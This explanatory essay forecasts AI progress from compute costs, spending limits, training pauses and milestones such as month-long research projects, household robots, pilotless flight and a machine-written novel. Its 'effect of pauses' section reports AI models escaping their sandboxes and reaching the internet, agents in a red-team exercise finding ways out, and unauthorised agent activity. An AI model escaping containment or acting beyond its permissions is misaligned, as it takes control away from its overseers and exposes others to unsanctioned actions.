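Money is a firmer limit. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek put the cost of leading systems in the hundreds of millions of dollars and thought a training run could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if trends continued. At Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5-fold annual growth, a run that cost $500 million in 2024 would cost about $900 billion in 2030. Companies could pay that only if their revenue grew enormously.

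If spending stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop. Chips would still deliver 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, and methods would still become about three times as efficient. Together, these would give 4.5-fold annual growth instead of nearly 16-fold, or a little over half as many doublings. If growth in the time horizon slowed in the same proportion, the horizon would double about every seven months instead of every four. Research on better methods also uses a lot of computing power, so the slowdown could be larger.

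Power and chips could become limits even if money is available, because companies need years to build power stations, transmission lines and chip factories. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that supplies would probably allow training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, some 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. On that estimate, these limits would matter more after 2030 than before.

The recent pace may also reflect a gain that companies can make only once. Training by trial and error, which gave models their reasoning skills, at first used a small share of total computing power. Raising that share from 1 to 50 percent gives this training 50 times as much computing power without any new chips, but after that the amount it uses can grow only about as fast as the total.

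People who expect fast progress can point out that METR found no major obstacle to progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, although it had changed its mind several times and was not confident. Existing abilities will get cheaper even if the best models stop improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task would fall at least fourfold a year even if investment did not grow. At a fourfold annual decline, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $244,000 in six years.

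### The effect of pauses

Pauses in training have so far made little difference to the pace of progress. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. That pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), and training resumed on 1 October.

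The two pauses total 25 days, less than a quarter of a doubling at METR's latest rate, and researchers could do other work during them. A six-month halt at every leading company would delay progress by up to 1.7 doublings.

Longer pauses are possible. During the September pause, OpenAI had agents attack its own defences, and the agents found ways to leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet. The company fixed those faults. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

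### Month-long research projects

Of the major advances machines may make next, the nearest is probably completing research projects that would take a person a month, at least where a computer can check the result. METR's trend points to this happening in 2027 or early 2028, and OpenAI's internal figures point to between late 2028 and 2030. Judgement is the main obstacle. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but is hard to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

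A convincing sign would be an agent that receives a broad question, works without help, and produces a result that specialists who don't know its author judge to be as useful as a colleague's. The developer would also have to publish the agent's failed attempts.

### Household robots

Robots are harder to forecast because there is no long series of measurements for them like METR's. Korinek expected robots that could do any human task to be more than five years away, though he thought AGI could help design them. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household robot, and planned to have employees guide it remotely through chores it had not learned.

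A useful household robot has to be very reliable. If it does 20 chores a day and succeeds at 99 percent of them, something goes wrong about every five days. To fail only once a month, it must succeed at 99.83 percent of them, and if each chore has 50 steps that all have to work, it can fail at only about one step in 30,000. Simulated practice helped racing drones, but kitchens vary widely and wet cloth is hard to simulate. Good evidence of this reliability would come from a trial in which robots do the laundry and dishes for months in ordinary homes chosen by someone other than the maker, and researchers count every remote intervention.

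### Pilotless passenger flight

Pilotless passenger flight has begun on a very small scale. In 2023 China's aviation regulator certified the EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft with no pilot. In 2025 it licensed two companies to carry paying passengers, initially on short sightseeing trips. A regular pilotless service between two cities would be a much larger step.

Airliners will take longer to automate because of the safety evidence regulators require. An early sign would be if they allowed flights with one pilot at the controls during cruise. Even if AI research accelerates sharply, it can't produce years of flight records in a few months, so a large airliner with no pilot on board looks unlikely before the late 2030s.

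### An acclaimed novel

Models can already produce enough words for a novel, and writing one requires no new hardware or official approval. Teaching them what makes a whole book good is harder. A person needs about seven hours to read 100,000 words, so collecting a million judgements of complete novels would take about seven million hours, while a computer can check a million small programs quickly. Developers could use models as judges instead, but METR still finds them weak at this kind of judgement.

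A major prize or lasting critical praise, won before anyone revealed that a machine wrote the book, would be stronger evidence than sales, because people might buy a famous "first AI novel" out of curiosity. The publisher would also have to show that no person had planned or edited the book, and say how many other machine-written novels had been thrown away.
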